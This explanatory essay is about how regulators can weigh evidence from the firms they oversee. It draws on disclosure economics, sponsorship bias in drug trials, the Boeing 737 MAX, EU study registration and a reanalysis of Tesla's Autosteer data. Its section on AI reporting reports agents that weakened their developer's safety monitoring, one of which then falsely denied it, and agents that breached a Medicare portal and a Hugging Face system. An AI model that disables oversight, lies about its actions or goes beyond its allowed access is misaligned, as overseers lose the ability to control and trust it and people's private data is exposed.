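A firm may also send the regulator nothing. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses boxes of apples to explain why silence should worry people. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many but can't lie about it. A buyer who is told nothing should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. Since buyers will assume the worst, the seller does best to reveal the true number.

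In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same conclusion and applies it to any interested party trying to persuade a decision-maker, including a regulated firm. If the regulator knew that the weedkiller's maker had run one sound study but never received the results, it should infer that the study had failed and lower its estimate from 10 percent to about 2 percent.

But the result depends on the strong assumptions that firms cannot lie, that disclosure costs them nothing, and that the regulator can tell when they are withholding something. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, explains that silence stops implying the worst if disclosure is costly or if the firm may have no information. If there is an even chance that the weedkiller's maker never ran a study, its silence lowers the estimate only from 10 percent to 6, because the regulator can't tell a firm with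 bad results from one that never looked. A regulator can prevent this by requiring the study.

Even companies with the best products may not disclose their quality. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite research on restaurant hygiene in which the highest-rated restaurants didn't display their ratings, while slightly lower-rated restaurants did, to distinguish themselves from worse ones.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to look at only some of the results. The seller shows the best ones, so a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst result shown. A regulator that reads a developer's ten-page summary of two hundred tests is in much the same position and shouldn't treat the results in it as typical.

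*Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes a model in which penalties for withholding information backfire. The seller discloses less often as either the damages or the chance of getting caught rises. This is likely because the damages go to buyers, who will pay more for a product the seller has disclosed nothing about if they expect compensation should it prove bad. A fine that goes to the government gives buyers no reason to pay more, so the model is a weak argument against fining firms that hide safety data.

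### What sponsorship does to results

The 20 percent chance of a flaw was a guess, but medicine has evidence on how much a sponsor's interest affects results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

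Sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely than other studies to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 17 to 37 percent) and 34 percent more likely to conclude in its favour overall (19 to 51 percent). Their conclusions also matched their own results less often. Yet they did no worse on the standard checks of method, so a regulator's checklist would have passed most of them. They assigned patients to treatments and followed them up about as well as other studies, and were more likely to have satisfactory blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment).

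Sponsors have other ways to influence a study. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several that the review's authors mention, including how the sponsor frames the question and words the conclusions. For example, a company could run an otherwise sound trial but give the rival drug at too low a dose.

The 27 percent gives a rough check on the guess about flaws. Suppose 43 of every 100 independent trials favour the drug. Raising that by 27 percent gives about 55, and so would a 20 percent chance of a flaw that always produces a favourable result. This attributes the whole difference to flaws, but some of it could arise without bias, because companies that drop unpromising products early will succeed in more of their trials. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called it "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases results,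 but the review rates its evidence as moderate in quality on whether products worked and low on overall conclusions.

The review's evidence on harms, which matters most to a safety regulator, is weaker still. Only four papers compared harms in sponsored and non-sponsored studies. Sponsored studies were 37 percent more likely to report favourable results on harms, but the confidence interval runs from 36 percent less likely to almost three times as likely. The review shows that regulators should discount sponsors' claims of benefit, but leaves open how much they should discount claims of safety.

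Industry-sponsored studies don't always report larger benefits. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies of statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs. The studies without industry funding found larger benefits. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions in the drug's favour, compared with 21 of 28 of the others. That difference could be due to chance, but it fits the Cochrane finding that a study's conclusions may not match its results.

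A regulator learns little from a favourable result if nearly every sponsored trial produces one. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92 percent of trials paid for entirely by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Suppose half of the products in the industry-funded trials really were better, and all of those succeeded. Then 84 percent of the other half must have succeeded too, and the likelihood ratio of a success would be under 1.2. The true ratio is probably higher, because people tend to cite successes and because companies may well test mostly good products. But a regulator should ask how often a firm's studies have gone against it before giving much weight to a favourable one.

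Sponsorship is a reason to raise the estimated chance that a study is flawed and to check it, but it doesn't show that the study is wrong. A regulator that disregards the study for its funding alone has set the likelihood ratio at 1, a much stronger claim than Cochrane's figures support.

### The regulator's own bias

The people judging the evidence have beliefs of their own to protect. MacCoun describes an experiment, published in 1993, in which J. J. Koehler gave people weak or strong beliefs about two made-up issues and then showed them studies of high or low quality. They rated studies that agreed with their new beliefs more favourably, especially if the beliefs were strong.

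In the other experiment, which used scientists, Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics and asked each to judge an invented study of extrasensory perception (ersby, 2013, *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*). The studies varied in quality and in whether they found an effect. About a third of the scientists replied, and both groups rated studies more highly when they agreed with the results. The sceptics did this somewhat more than the parapsychologists, but the difference was only marginally significant.

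This is awkward for a regulator, which would like to think it employs sceptics. An earlier experiment by Mahoney, which MacCoun also describes, found something similar among experts in changing behaviour through rewards. Reviewers who disliked a paper's results were more likely to notice an accidental typing error that had some bearing on the methods.

This behaviour is partly defensible. The regulator in the weedkiller example raised its estimate of a flaw from 20 to 67 percent purely because the result surprised it. But the posterior of 28 percent already includes that adjustment. If an official now enters 67 percent into the formula as the probability of a flaw, the posterior falls to 13 percent because the official has counted the same doubt twice. It would be very easy to make this mistake without noticing.

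Regulators can avoid this by judging the methods before seeing the results. A reviewer reads the protocol, the data-collection records and the analysis plan, writes down the study's power, its false positive rate and the chance of a flaw, and only then sees what the study found. Officials with different priors should be able to agree on these figures. If they can't, they at least know that they disagree about the study rather than the weedkiller.

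EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment that offers some evidence that blinding would help. Researchers sent 210 reviewers at two medical journals one of two versions of the same trial, which differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers who saw the successful version gave the methods higher marks and found fewer errors. They were favouring positive results in general, which isn't quite the same as defending a belief, but they couldn't have done so without seeing the result.

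Blinding is impossible when a firm has already announced its findings. MacCoun describes an easier fix from a 1985 study by Lord and colleagues. Asking people how they would have judged the same study if it had come out the other way removed their bias, while telling them to be unbiased did nothing.

No evidence can move a regulator who gives a claim a probability of zero, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. An official who is certain that the weedkiller kills bees would have to dismiss even a thousand flawless studies that found it doesn't. If the official instead saw a one-in-a-million chance that it doesn't kill bees, about seven independent studies of the verified kind would raise that probability above 90 percent.

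People can be certain of a benefit as well as a danger. *Making better decisions in groups* gives the example of surgeons in the 1940s who were convinced that removing the tonsils would help everyone, and who did not change their minds after a report from Britain's Medical Research Council. Less extreme starting beliefs usually matter less than people fear. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* models how a scientific community comes to accept claims. In that model, the community's initial belief strongly affects its chance of accepting a false claim only if its experiments are very error-prone and its standard of proof is weak.

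### What zero failures prove

Developers often offer a clean record as evidence, such as a fleet of self-driving cars that hasn't killed anyone. The strength of this evidence depends on how many deaths one would have expected anyway. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety.

American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Let *R* be the chance of driving one mile without a death. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *R*^*n*. To show with 95 percent confidence that a fleet is no more deadly than human drivers, *n* must be large enough that a fleet with the human death rate would get through without a death only 5 percent of the time:

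*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*R*) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles without a death. For 95 percent confidence, that distance is roughly three divided by the death rate per mile being tested, since ln(0.05) is close to −3. If one person dies along the way, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the fleet's own death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, according to Kalra and Paddock.

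Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then, with 11 crashes and no deaths. Human drivers would also drive that far without a death 98.6 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio was at most about 1.01. A regulator would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the cars would kill someone from Google's truthful statement that they never had. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would have been informative.

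Even 275 million miles without a death are weaker evidence than "95 percent confidence" suggests. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the cars are twice as safe as people and a 90 percent chance that they are only as safe. Cars that are twice as safe would complete the distance without a death 22 percent of the time, against 5 percent for the others. The result is therefore about 4.5 times as likely if the cars are twice as safe, which raises the probability that they are from 10 percent to 33 percent.

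The benchmark also changes over time. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* gives the American death rate for 2024 as 1.20 per 100 million miles, which would cut the required mileage to about 250 million. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. They point out that federal rules make companies report crashes but not the miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. They say only Waymo had published enough data for a rigorous analysis by December 2025. That is a point in Waymo's favour, although a company with a good record has the most to gain from publishing it.

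The same arithmetic applies to AI models. A developer that runs 10,000 tests without one dangerous answer has shown, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the model handles a million requests a day, it could still give up to about 300 dangerous answers daily. This estimate holds only if the tests resemble ordinary use.

### The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials

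In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published non-binding draft guidance on how companies may use this kind of reasoning. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* covers trials in which Bayesian methods support the main conclusion. The FDA expects the methods to be especially useful for rare diseases and for children, where there are few patients to study.

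The draft lets a company define success as a high enough posterior probability that the drug's benefit exceeds some minimum. A probability of 98 percent leaves a 2 percent chance that the drug falls short, and the company and the agency have to decide whether that chance is small enough in the circumstances. The draft also lets them set the threshold by weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one, as in the weedkiller example.

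The draft also discusses sceptical priors, which make a large benefit harder to establish. They might suit a drug when closely related drugs have repeatedly failed in trials, although the FDA says they haven't been standard practice.

In these trials the company usually proposes the prior, so it influences both the starting point and the evidence. The draft asks the company to justify the prior and fix it in the trial's protocol. When a company wants to build a prior from earlier trials, the FDA suggests that choosing the method before seeing those trials' results may help. It also recommends simulating what happens if the new data conflict with the prior, and says it is often helpful to repeat the analysis with a prior that assumes very little. If the drug succeeds only under the company's own prior, the agency can see that the new trial alone hasn't settled the question.

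## Obtain the findings the developer has not volunteered

As the weedkiller example showed, one favourable study can mean very little if the firm ran others that the regulator never saw. The regulator therefore needs the whole record before weighing any part of it, and can't count on the firm to send the unfavourable studies.

Agencies can require firms to register studies before starting them, so that nobody can quietly drop one that goes badly. They can also require firms to report adverse findings as they arise, including findings from work that nobody planned as a safety study. Officials with a subpoena (a legal order to hand over documents or testify) or a right to inspect can search for themselves, but they need some idea of what to look for. Often only employees can tell them, and employees will want protection from dismissal first. None of this works well unless a firm stands to lose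 more by hiding a result than by reporting it.

In the case of Boeing's 737 MAX, a crucial test result stayed inside the company until after two planes had crashed.

### The software and its single sensor

The 737 MAX was a new version of a 1967 airliner. Its larger engines made it handle badly close to a stall, when the nose is too high for the wings to hold the plane up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to correct this. A sensor on the fuselage measured the angle at which the plane met the oncoming air. If the angle grew too large, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

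*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes how MCAS became more powerful during development. At first it worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The plane had a sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS would keep pushing the nose down. Boeing had built a more cautious version of MCAS for an Air Force tanker. That version took readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the stick.

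On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The next day the same fault struck the same plane with a different crew, who had no such help. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

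### The four-second assumption

Pilots train for an emergency called a runaway stabiliser, in which the motor starts moving the stabiliser on its own. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, presumed in its guidance that pilots would recognise the emergency and respond within four seconds. Boeing assumed they would respond to an MCAS misfire in the same way. In a joint review after the crashes, aviation authorities from several countries found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times and could not tell what it was based on. The guidance also suited MCAS badly, because a failed sensor sets off several other warnings at once. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that Boeing had never tested how pilots coped with all of them together.

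Boeing did have some evidence about pilots' reaction times, and it contradicted the company's assumption. On 1 November 2012 one of its engineers emailed two test pilots about simulator sessions in which MCAS had misfired during a tight turn. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, had responded in about four seconds. The other had taken more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", which the FAA defines as a failure likely to kill several people, normally with the loss of the plane. The engineer asked whether Boeing should rate the failure as catastrophic "with the assumption that not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". The faster pilot replied that more analysis was needed, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

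Between 2015 and 2018, Boeing recorded the ten-second result in six successive versions of an internal document on what MCAS had to do. The last version dates from June 2018, when the plane was already carrying passengers, four months before the first crash.

### How four seconds became one sensor

The reaction time mattered because it helped determine how reliable MCAS had to be. FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024) explains that the more severe a failure is, the less often the FAA permits it to happen. A catastrophic failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Under a scheme the FAA commonly accepts, a "hazardous" failure may happen up to a hundred times as often, and a "major" one up to ten thousand times as often. Under FAA guidance, the failure of a single component should also never be enough to cause a catastrophe.

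If pilots responded in four seconds, an MCAS misfire was less than catastrophic, and Boeing did not rate it severe enough to need a second sensor. Boeing rated it hazardous in internal documents, while Aviation Week reports that it ended up in the "major" category. Both may be right, since the documents describe only tests in tight turns. If pilots took ten seconds, the misfire was catastrophic, and a design that relied on one sensor would have been very hard to defend.

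The result would also have mattered after the first crash, when the FAA estimated the risk of leaving MCAS as it was. The agency had just issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to stop a runaway stabiliser, and assumed that only one pilot in a hundred would fail to respond properly. Even with that assumption, it forecast more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's thirty-year life, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

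If one pilot in a hundred fails, the chance that exactly one of two test pilots will fail is about 2 percent. If one in four fails, the chance is 37.5 percent, so the simulator result was about 19 times as likely at the higher failure rate. This comparison is rough, because two pilots are a tiny sample and they were dealing with an early version of MCAS in an unusual manoeuvre. But a failure rate of one in four would have multiplied the forecast number of crashes by 25, so the FAA had good reason to want more simulator sessions.

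### Why no rule required Boeing to tell

Boeing told the committee that it had found no record of sending the six documents to the FAA and that nothing had required it to. The main reporting rule then in force, dating from around 1970, required manufacturers to report failures, malfunctions and defects once they had occurred, so it did not cover a bad simulator session years before the plane flew. Manufacturers also had to submit safety assessments, but these sometimes went to company employees authorised to act for the FAA. At least four such employees at Boeing knew of the simulator result, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the agency. In early 2019 the FAA drafted its own review of MCAS and found no breach of its rules.

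Boeing had a strong financial reason to play MCAS down. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and held options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact". In 2016 Boeing got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The engineer's 2012 email had asked whether pilots who knew about MCAS and had trained for it would react fast enough, but most pilots would now fly without that knowledge or training.

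Boeing may have withheld the test without anyone deciding to hide it. Michael Teal, the programme's chief engineer, approved the more powerful MCAS in 2016 and said he first learned of the ten-second result in 2020, while preparing for an interview with the committee's staff. A large company can withhold a finding simply because nobody has the job of passing it on. A reporting duty helps in that case too, by making someone responsible for doing so.

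The 2012 email became public almost eight years after the session. To find it and other evidence, the committee sent 12 letters requesting records, received about 600,000 pages, held two dozen interviews and heard from numerous whistleblowers. Democratic staff alone wrote the report, as CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes* points out, but its account of the simulator test is based on Boeing's own documents. Few regulators would have the resources to search this thoroughly for every product, and this search began only after 346 people had died.

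### What Congress changed

The U.S. Congress' *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020) extended the duty to report to failures that have not yet happened. A manufacturer must now tell the FAA about any failure that it "anticipates or has concluded" would be hazardous or catastrophic. It must also describe the possible failures of any system that can move the controls without the pilots' command, and the pilots' manual must explain that system. If the manufacturer later learns anything that would materially alter what it has submitted, it must disclose that too.

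Under these rules, Boeing would have had to report an MCAS misfire, but perhaps not a pilot's slow response to it. A firm could truthfully tell the FAA that the failure was hazardous, assume that pilots would respond in four seconds, and not disclose a session in which one took ten. Another part of the act addresses this by barring the FAA from delegating the safety assessment of a critical system until the agency itself has validated the assumptions about human behaviour. An official who has to validate an assumed reaction time will naturally ask for the reaction times the company has measured.

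The act sets a penalty of up to $1 million for each knowing violation. That is far less than the $200 million or more that Boeing stood to lose on its Southwest contract, although one cover-up could involve many violations. The act also requires manufacturers to run a confidential system for employees to report hazards, and to send the FAA a summary of the reports at least twice a year. It extends whistleblower protection to people who design and build aircraft, including contractors.

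The FAA has been slow to turn the disclosure duty into detailed regulation. It proposed a rule in January 2024, three years after the act, and estimated that the extra cost would be minimal because manufacturers already submit much of the information. In March 2026 it was still issuing guidance by notice, in *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2026).

### Listing studies before the results are in

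A duty to report bad results works only if the firm recognises a result as bad. The European Union's food-safety law avoids this problem by requiring companies to report the studies themselves, whatever they find. Regulation 2019/1381 followed a petition against the weedkiller glyphosate, which more than a million people signed, partly because they distrusted industry studies. Since March 2021, a company that commissions a study to support an application for a pesticide, food additive or similar product must notify the European Food Safety Authority without delay of the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the start and planned finish dates. The laboratory must also notify the authority, so officials can check one set of notifications against the other.

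If an application relies on a study that the company never notified, the authority treats the application as invalid unless the company has a good reason. The company can notify the study late and apply again, but the authority then waits six months before checking the new application. The same wait applies if the company notified a study but left out its results. If officials notice the omission only after the scientific assessment has begun, they pause the assessment until six months after the missing data arrive.

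The weedkiller maker with five studies could no longer submit only the favorable one. Officials don't have to prove that it meant to deceive anyone, and a six-month delay to a new product can cost more than a fine. The threat of delay would be much weaker for a firm whose product was already on sale.

The rule covers only studies that a company commissions to support an application, so a firm can still run informal trials first and notify the regulator only of the study it expects to pass. Boeing's simulator session, which engineers ran while still working out the design, might well have fallen outside a similar rule for aircraft.

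### What AI developers must report

AI incident laws mostly resemble the old aviation rule, in that something has to go wrong before the duty begins.

| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
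| California's SB 53 | Loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights, if someone dies or is injured; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same incidents as in California | 72 hours |

These definitions leave out most near misses. California's may not cover an AI agent that breaks into a computer system without hurting anyone, as happened at Hugging Face. The clause on deception comes closest to covering a warning sign. It applies when a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The developer makes the first judgement about both the risk and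 the test.

Test results come under separate rules. In the EU, the developer of a model with systemic risk must document its evaluations and their results for the AI Office, and companies that signed the code of practice send the office a report on each model before release. The code calls for random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, which are less likely to mislead than examples the company chooses. California requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model, and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But the developer writes these summaries, and none of the three laws requires it to list every safety test it ran, so a regulator can't tell whether a reported success was the only one in five tests.

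Developers run automated tests constantly while training a model, so a literal copy of the food-safety rule would not work here, but a narrower version looks workable. The developer would register the tests it intends to use to decide whether a model is safe to release, along with the result that would count as a failure on each, and would then report all the results. It would also report any result from other work that its staff judged to be evidence of a severe danger, as aircraft makers now must.

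### OpenAI's disclosures and the FTC's demands

OpenAI has told the public more than these laws seem to require. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two further cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. These disclosures run against OpenAI's interest, so outsiders can generally believe them, but outsiders shouldn't treat 19 as the total number of cases.

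Regulators also can't rely on OpenAI to disclose incidents promptly. In June one of its agents breached a portal holding data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not find out until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". California's law would probably not have helped, because nobody was hurt and any report would have gone to a California state office. A regulator would want to know how much of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the breach, because slow detection calls for better monitoring, while a reporting deadline would help if the company knew and said nothing.

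American officials have now used compulsory powers. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

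Subpoenas can reach near misses and unpublished tests that the reporting laws leave out. But the FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive conduct, so it may not ask for a result that doesn't contradict what the company told its customers. It may also fail to ask for a document it doesn't know exists, but an employee could tell regulators about it. SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but only those whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who found the AI equivalent of Boeing's 2012 email would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

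### Would firms stop looking?

Companies that must report whatever they find may decide to investigate less. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell examined this objection in a 2012 model of companies that can pay to learn about their products' risks. In the model, requiring companies to disclose what they already know benefits the public. But companies investigate more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep bad news to themselves, and the benefit of the extra knowledge may outweigh the loss of disclosure.

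This is a serious worry for AI because much of what outsiders know about dangerous behaviour comes from research that developers chose to do and publish. If each of OpenAI's 19 cases led to a subpoena, other companies might decide to keep fewer logs.

Regulators can respond by requiring developers to look for risks as well as report them. The EU already obliges developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. That sets a minimum, though no rule can force a company to be curious. Companies also have their own reasons to test. Boeing ran its simulator sessions because it needed to know how the plane would behave, and a disclosure rule would not have changed that. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, disclosure rules don't discourage testing if firms have to pay for any harm their products do, whether or not they knew of the risk, because ignorance then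 saves them nothing.

Agencies can also make honest reporting less risky for developers by keeping reports confidential. U.S. Code's *Limitation on disclosure of safety information* bars the FAA from releasing safety information that companies submit voluntarily, or reports that manufacturers' employees make through a confidential system. SB 53 likewise exempts incident reports from California's public records law. This secrecy prevents outside researchers from checking the reports, but a regulator is still better off learning of a near miss in confidence than not learning of it at all.

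Regulators should penalize developers for concealing a finding, and only rarely for the finding itself. The 2020 aviation act partly does this. When the FAA sets a fine, it must consider how long the company knew about the danger without disclosing it, so a manufacturer that reports a bad simulator session the same week has much less to fear from the fine than one that withholds the result for six years.

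## Rerun the developer's analysis on the underlying data

Even after obtaining a developer's findings, a regulator often has only totals calculated from records it hasn't seen. Someone outside the firm should repeat the calculation using those records. This usually costs far less than a new trial and can overturn a widely accepted result.

The outsider needs the raw records, with a row for each car, patient or test. They also need exposure data, such as miles driven or years spent taking a drug, which measure how much chance there was for something to go wrong. They need the definitions, because a "crash" can mean a scratched bumper or a wrecked car, and the code or formula behind the original result, so they can tell why if their answer differs.

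Reanalysis can catch arithmetic mistakes, blanks treated as zeros, cases left out of the count, and comparisons between unlike groups. It can't detect events that nobody recorded or fix a badly designed study. If a weedkiller maker placed its test hives upwind of the sprayed field, an outsider who recounted the bees would get the same wrong answer, and only a new trial would help.

### Tesla's Autosteer and the missing miles

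In May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA investigated and reported in January 2017 that it had found no defect. It also reported that the rate of crashes that set off an air bag had fallen by almost 40 percent after Teslas received Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted the finding the same day, and Tesla cited it again in 2018 after another driver died while using Autopilot.

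Tesla supplied the data and NHTSA did the calculation. The agency published neither the number of crashes nor the number of miles, so nobody else could check the result. Quality Control Systems Corp., a small data-analysis company in Maryland, tried to, and described what it found in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). It requested the data under the Freedom of Information Act in February 2017, got no substantive reply for four months, and sued. NHTSA then refused the request, saying that releasing the data would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm".

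In September 2018 the judge declined to rule for either side but found little merit in the arguments for secrecy, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims*. The agency had also said it was protecting its internal deliberations, but the judge noted that its investigator seemed simply to have divided crashes by miles. The government released the data that November, 641 days after the request.

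The data covered 43,781 cars. NHTSA had counted 86 air bag crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer and 192 in 235.9 million miles after it. By that count, the crash rate fell 39 percent, from 1.33 to 0.81 per million miles.

Dividing a car's miles into "before" and "after" Autosteer requires knowing its mileage when Autosteer was installed. NHTSA asked Tesla for that figure, but Tesla supplied the last odometer reading before installation and the first reading after it. Where the two readings matched, NHTSA had the exact mileage. If they were 2,000 and 9,000 miles, the car had received Autosteer at some unknown point in between. NHTSA counted the first 2,000 miles as "before" and everything past 9,000 as "after", and left out the 7,000 in between. If Tesla reported only the later reading, NHTSA gave the car no "before" miles at all but still counted the crashes.

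| What Tesla reported about mileage at installation | Cars | Crashes before | Miles counted before | Crashes after | Miles counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Two readings with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Later reading only | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| Neither reading (NHTSA assumed the car came with Autosteer) | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |
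| All cars, including 135 with other gaps | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 million | 192 | 235.9 million |

The bottom half of the table lists 18 crashes as happening before Autosteer was installed, in cars that NHTSA recorded as having driven no miles by then. Removing only those crashes reduces the fall in the crash rate from 39 percent to 22 percent.

A further problem is that the 8,881 cars with a gap between their readings have about 58 million uncounted miles, about 2.6 times the miles that NHTSA counted before Autosteer. The crash rate in this group rose by about 60 percent after installation if all of those miles were driven before it, and fell by 77 percent if they were all driven after it. The actual change is somewhere between, and the data can't narrow the range much. Quality Control Systems Corp. found that the uncounted miles were heavily concentrated in cars with very few "before" miles,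 so NHTSA's method probably overstated the crash rate before Autosteer more than the rate after it.

The crash rate can be calculated without missing data only for the 5,714 cars with exact mileage, 13 percent of the total. Their rate rose 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21 crashes per million miles.

That figure isn't reliable evidence that Autosteer made Teslas more dangerous, either. Nobody knows why Tesla had exact readings for those cars, so they may not be typical. A car that was wrecked and scrapped before Autosteer came out would never have entered the data, which would make the earlier period look safer than it was. Of the 86 cars with a crash before installation, 83 were back on the road afterwards, a surprisingly high number. Some of the early miles also date from before Tesla had switched on automatic emergency braking and other safety features, which biases the comparison the other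 way. The company's statistical model produced the odd result that cars with more miles were less likely to have had an air bag crash. This could be because crashed cars spend time in the repair shop, or because the data are wrong. The data also don't record whether Autosteer was on at the time of any crash.

The reanalysis therefore discredited the 40 percent figure but did not replace it. NHTSA's method could have shown a large fall in the crash rate whether Autosteer helped, hurt or did nothing, so the finding's likelihood ratio was close to 1.

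NHTSA had backed away from the figure in May 2018, before the data came out, calling its calculation a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology", as Insurance Journal reported. It said it had only wanted to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, which might have justified further investigation. Rough data can sensibly be used for that kind of check, but the missing miles made these data unreliable even for that, because they could have hidden a real increase in the crash rate.

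When the reanalysis appeared, the agency said it was reviewing it "with interest". Tesla replied that the data represented only about 1 percent of the miles its cars had driven on Autopilot, according to Claims Journal. That was a fair point against relying on the 59 percent figure, but Tesla had relied on the 40 percent figure, which came from the same data. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told the same outlet that an overworked agency had done a rough calculation that took on more importance than anyone intended. NHTSA could have made a much better comparison by asking Tesla for data on cars of the same models and years that never received Autopilot.

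### Rosiglitazone and the heart attacks in RECORD

The regulator in the Autosteer case believed a reassuring figure too readily. The FDA, by contrast, doubted GlaxoSmithKline's (GSK's) reassuring trial of its diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia), but an outside check largely supported the company.

The doubts began in 2007, when Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials of the drug and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43 percent higher with rosiglitazone (95 percent confidence interval, 3 to 98 percent). The trials contained few heart attacks, and Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009) warned in *Rosiglitazone* that results pooled from so few events can change a good deal with the choice of statistical method.

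GSK was running its own large trial, RECORD, which European regulators had requested when they approved the drug in 2000. It compared rosiglitazone plus one standard drug with two standard drugs in 4,447 patients. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* gives the final results, after an average of five and a half years. The two groups had almost the same rate of death or hospital admission from heart and circulatory disease (hazard ratio 0.99, interval 0.85 to 1.16). The estimated rate of heart attacks was 14 percent higher with rosiglitazone, but the interval ran from 20 percent lower to 63 percent higher.

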